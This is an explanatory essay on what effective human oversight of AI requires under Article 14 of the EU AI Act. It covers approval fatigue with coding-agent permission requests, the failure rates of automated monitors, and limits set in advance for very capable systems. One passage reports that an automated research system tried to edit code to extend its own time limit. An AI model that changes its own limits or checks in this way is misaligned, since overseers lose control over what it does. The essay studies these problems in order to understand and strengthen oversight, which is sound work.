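Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires companies to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many that employers, schools and immigration authorities use to make decisions about people.

The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a briefing by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that already have to meet EU safety rules.

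### Article 14, clause by clause

In the current text, which the European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces, the fourth paragraph lists five things that an overseer must be in a position to do:

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Closest state |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, monitor it and detect anomalies | Some objectual understanding of the system |
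| (b) | Remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems | Knowing-that, kept in mind |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Knowing what the output means |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | None in particular; this is a power |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | A power, plus knowing what stopping will do |

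An official at a dam could begin to meet clause (a) by memorizing a list of the forecasting system's weaknesses, such as that it does badly when snow is melting. But she must also be able to detect "unexpected performance", which nobody can list in advance. To notice a strange forecast, she needs a rough idea of how the forecast should change with the rain. Clause (a) therefore comes closest to requiring a good mechanic's ability to answer what-if questions, though the questions are more about how the system behaves than how it works inside.

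Clause (c) requires something more like understanding the statement of a theorem without following its proof. If the screen shows "600, 90%", the official has to know whether that means a 90% chance of at least 600 cubic metres per second or a 90% chance of something close to 600. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, point out that the paragraph never mentions the system's input, which can matter as much as its output. An official who reads the forecast correctly may not know that it came from a stuck gauge. They also find clause (b) out of place because it covers one bias but leaves out other biases, exhaustion and boredom.

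Clause (e) gives a stop button as an example, which works well for a factory robot. At the dam, stopping everything while the gates are shut is unsafe if a storm is coming.

These duties are weaker than they look. The company that supplies the system must enable overseers to do these things, "as appropriate and proportionate", so it can comply even if a particular overseer never tries to understand the system. Another article requires the organization that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The fourth paragraph also doesn't require anyone to approve an action before it happens. Only the fifth does, for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border control.

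No clause requires the overseer to understand why a recommended action is right. The official could know the forecasting system's limits, read its output correctly and be free to overrule it, and still not know there is a village below the dam. A court might decide that oversight like this isn't "effective", but it would have to base that decision on the general aim of reducing risk, because the list doesn't include such understanding.

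### How much an overseer must know

Sterz and colleagues, who include philosophers, lawyers, psychologists and computer scientists, try to define "effective". On their account, a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has:

1. causal power, meaning that she can make a real difference to the system or its effects;
2. epistemic access, meaning sufficient knowledge of the situation in which she has to decide;
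3. self-control, meaning that she can choose any course open to her and carry it out;
4. fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risks.

The official would lack causal power if the gates opened no matter what she said, and self-control if she had been awake for thirty hours. She might lack fitting intentions if she cared only about her brother's farm.

For epistemic access, the overseer needs to know what the system is doing, what the risks are, how she can intervene, what each intervention would lead to, and which result is best. She could learn some of this as separate facts, but knowing what each intervention would lead to means answering what-if questions, and deciding which result is best can take moral judgement, as when the town's safety conflicts with the farmers' need for water.

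Sterz and colleagues add that she doesn't need perfect knowledge, only enough to achieve her aims. How much she needs depends on the choices she has to make. A worker beside a factory robot may need only to see that someone is in danger and know where the stop button is. The official has to choose between releases of 200 and 170, so she needs either the formula for the lake or a very good checklist. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave the amount open because no single amount would suit every job.

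They also hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. Oddly, an official who skipped her training might then lack epistemic access, and so would not be responsible for a flood she failed to prevent. They could reply that she was responsible for skipping the training, since she knew what she was doing at the time. That seems right, but then nobody can judge her responsibility only by what she knew on the night of the flood.

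Causal power may also affect how much people feel they know. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people supervised a drone that crashed. Those given no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the crash than those who had one.

### Clicking "approve"

An approval button gives a person causal power because nothing happens until she clicks it, but Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that this doesn't make her an overseer. They call a person a gate if the process can't produce a decision without her, and a switch if it runs by itself but she can change or stop it. An older scale of automation puts these on neighbouring levels, with the computer acting only if a person approves on one level and acting unless she vetoes it in time on the other. For example, if a system proposes releasing water from a lake and the official falls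 asleep, the water stays in the lake if she is a gate but is released if she is a switch.

Someone who clicks "approve" on everything without judgement is part of the chain that leads to the decision, but Baum and Laux deny that she is an overseer, because an overseer must be prepared to monitor the system and intervene, and in a position to do so. They think this distinction matters in law. EU data protection law has a rule about decisions "based solely on automated processing". On a plain reading, a company could escape that rule by adding a clerk who clicks "approve", but the clerk would not satisfy Article 14 of the EU AI Act.

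This is convincing, and close to what Faden and Beauchamp said about John, the patient who goes along with his doctor's plan without authorizing it. Baum and Laux also claim that an overseer, in that role, always stands outside the process, which is harder to accept. An official who carefully checks every release before she signs seems to be overseeing the system, even though the gates can't open without her. They would say that she has two roles, and that this makes it harder for her to keep a critical distance. That is a useful warning for her agency, which could have somebody else review her decisions, but it hardly shows that her checks aren't oversight.

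### One fly in a laboratory

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, Passi and Singh describe what checking an AI system's work involves. For their fieldwork, they observed and talked with scientists in a computational biology laboratory who test AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools such as a code editor. The scientists write a task that resembles ordinary lab work, run an agent on it, and examine the agent's output and logs. Passi and Singh also interviewed people who build and use agents.

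In one task, an agent had to work out how a light affected the speed of fruit flies. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those figures across the group. The agent's answer was close enough to pass, but Ryo, the lead researcher, called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". When the scientists checked its method, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the group, and that this fly happened to be near the average.

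In an invented example, five flies speed up by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 millimetres per second, so the average increase is 3. An agent that uses only the middle fly also gets 3, but by luck, because the fastest fly would have given 5. A scientist who trusted the agent's answer would have a true belief but not knowledge, like the official who read the right level off a stuck gauge.

Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging through the air. Ryo could check part of this at a glance by plotting the leg positions. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls, and if they rise together, something has gone wrong. The plot was much less help in catching frame-numbering errors. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so frame 100 in Python is frame 101 in MATLAB. If an agent moves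 data between them without correcting for this, every label is attached to the wrong frame, but the code still runs without errors and the plot still looks plausible.

Logs often don't help either. In another study that Passi and Singh describe, five cooperating agents had to find the westernmost and easternmost US cities where presidents were born. They exchanged 90 messages, which produced a 7,230-word log. Even with such a log, users often can't tell why an agent chose a tool or changed its strategy.

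Passi and Singh conclude that oversight has four components: knowledge of what the system can and can't do, observation of what it is doing, control over how it works, and timely intervention when it fails. Builders tend to concentrate on intervention, for example by adding a pause button, which is little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. Unlike Sterz and colleagues, Passi and Singh separate knowing from observing. For example, the official may understand the river well but have no reading from the tributary tonight.

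The fieldwork shows how such errors get past people, but not how often. It may also make oversight look easier than it is, since these scientists designed the tasks and knew how an agent should do them.

Without such knowledge of the agent's methods, an overseer may end up redoing the work. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check the grades an AI system had given to 82 exam answers. Participants often tried to check every answer, which left them about 15 seconds for each. They found this frustrating and ineffective, and wanted to know more about the system's strengths and weaknesses so they could check where it was likely to be wrong.

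### How often people say yes

The best figures on approval come from coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's computer. Many ask for permission before they run a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests.

That doesn't prove that they are careless. If only one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect overseer would approve 99.9% of them. A better test is whether people refuse the dangerous ones. In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task, and at some point each saw a request to run a plainly dangerous command. An automated check judged the same commands:

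| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automated check blocked 89%. If either could have stopped a command, 110 dangerous ones would still have got through, only six fewer than with the automated check alone. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

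Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with the automated check. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most developers. The 89% is also hard to judge without knowing the share of safe commands that the check would block, because a check that blocked everything would score 100%. Even so, 13.6% is so low that most of the testers were probably not reading the requests.

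People who approve an agent's permission requests might not learn much from reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) notes that these requests show the command but not what it will do to the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but whoever approves it allows whatever code is in that script. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most requests in real products are a single line like this, which is the least informative kind. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that Anthropic's agent presents. They may judge plans more critically because they can understand them, but they may also reject a safe plan because they want a different one.

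Other studies suggest that scrutiny declines with practice. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public projects in 2025. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in earlier reviews to 36.8% in later ones, and they wrote 22% fewer comments in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. Approval of code written by human programmers fell over the same months, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient about everything. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the change. But in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time.

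*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than those who didn't, perhaps because they used agents more. But the result is discouraging for clause (b) of Article 14, because it suggests that people can be well aware of a danger and still approve actions without looking closely.

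Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. In Baum and Laux's terms, they had changed from gates to switches. This could be better oversight than approving everything, but only if they interrupt at the right moments, and the interruption rate doesn't show whether they do.

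### The system, the action and the grounds for trust

The developers who approved "python3 setup.py" may have known a great deal about coding agents. They didn't know what was in the script. "Understanding the AI" can refer to at least three things:

- **The system.** The official may understand how the forecasting system behaves, when it fails, or how it works inside.
- **The action.** She may understand what the water will do if the gates open, and what it will do if they stay shut.
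- **The grounds for trust.** She may understand why the system deserves to be believed, for instance because it has been right in many storms like this one.

A person can have any one of these without the others. The programmer who built the forecasting system may never have heard of the village. An auditor who has checked the system's record may not know where the water goes. Ryo caught errors because he knew how flies walk and how his laboratory calculates an average, and he could have done so knowing very little about how the agent worked inside.

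Article 14 is mainly about the system, but a person answering a permission request has to judge an action. Understanding the action is usually most useful to someone who has to approve a release, since it lets her catch the missing zero or notice the tributary. When she can't check something herself, as with the inflow forecast, she needs reasons to trust it. Understanding the system matters mostly because it lets her recognize when those reasons no longer hold.

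Emily Sullivan's work on machine learning supports putting the system's inner workings last. She argues that people can use an opaque model to understand the world if they have enough evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to be about. She calls a lack of this evidence link uncertainty. For example, nobody can follow all the calculations of a program that distinguishes skin cancer from harmless moles in photographs, but the program can add to doctors' understanding of the disease because they already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous. Sullivan contrasts this with a program that predicts people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces, where there is little evidence about what connects facial appearance to orientation.

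If she is right, the official can learn about the river from a forecasting system that nobody can follow, provided hydrologists have shown that the rain and soil measurements it uses determine the inflow. The official would still need to learn what the inflow depends on, which she can't do from the number 600 alone. She could learn some of this by running the system again with half the rain.

Opacity does make it harder to establish the link. The program that told wolves from huskies by the snow could easily have seemed to recognize the animals. Its developers had deliberately trained it on photographs with snow behind only the wolves. Even when the link is well established, the official can learn a lot about rivers from a model that is still wrong too often to justify opening the gates.

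### When the system is far more capable

Perhaps none of this will help for long. If an AI system is much better at a task than its overseer, she may be unable to tell a brilliant proposal from a bad one, and she will usually be wrong when she overrules the system. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge the irony of having people oversee systems meant to overcome human imperfections. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of more than a hundred studies, which found that combining people with an AI system lowered performance where the system was better than people. Passi and Singh add that a very reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because users become complacent.

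An overseer who makes more mistakes than the system can still be useful where refusing does little harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 10 are wrong. An overseer catches 8 of these but also refuses 50 of the 990 good ones, so the number of bad decisions rises from 10 to 52. If a wrong approval does 100 times as much harm as a needless refusal, the total harm still falls from 1,000 units to 250. If the two are equally harmful, it rises from 10 units to 52. Refusing a command that deletes files often does little harm, but refusing at the dam can flood the town.

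One reply is that the official doesn't need to match the system's ability, because checking a proposal is often easier than finding it. She can work out what a release of 170 will do even if she would never have thought of it. But this depends on how complicated the action is. Nobody could work through a plan with 5,000 gate movements at twelve reservoirs over a month.

For such cases, Baum and Laux suggest that people set limits before the system starts and revise them as they see what it does. The official could forbid any movement that raises the river's flow at the village above 250 cubic metres per second. She can fully understand that limit without understanding the plan, though it protects only against dangers that someone has thought of. The system must also be unable to change the limit. Passi and Singh describe an automated research system from Sakana AI that tried to edit the code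 to extend a time limit when its experiments ran over.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing oversight among people who watch individual decisions, people who look for patterns over weeks and redesign the system, and people who enforce the rules. No single person would then have to understand everything, but each may assume that somebody else has understood the part that matters. The paper also warns that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for harms they have no power to prevent.

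Another AI system could do the checking, as Anthropic's automated check does. The official would then need grounds for trusting the checker. In tests, Anthropic's check missed 12% of artificial attacks at first and 7% after the company improved it. Anthropic still recommends that people review actions themselves when the stakes are high.

These replies show that people can keep some control over a system they can't match, but they don't give the official an understanding of each action. If she sets limits on the plan for the twelve reservoirs and lets it run, she has approved the limits and the decision to rely on the system within them, much as Anna approved letting her surgeon choose. She hasn't approved gate movement 3,417 for reasons specific to that movement. If her agency wants her to approve each movement that way, it will have to restrict the system to plans she can follow, even when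 a better plan is available.
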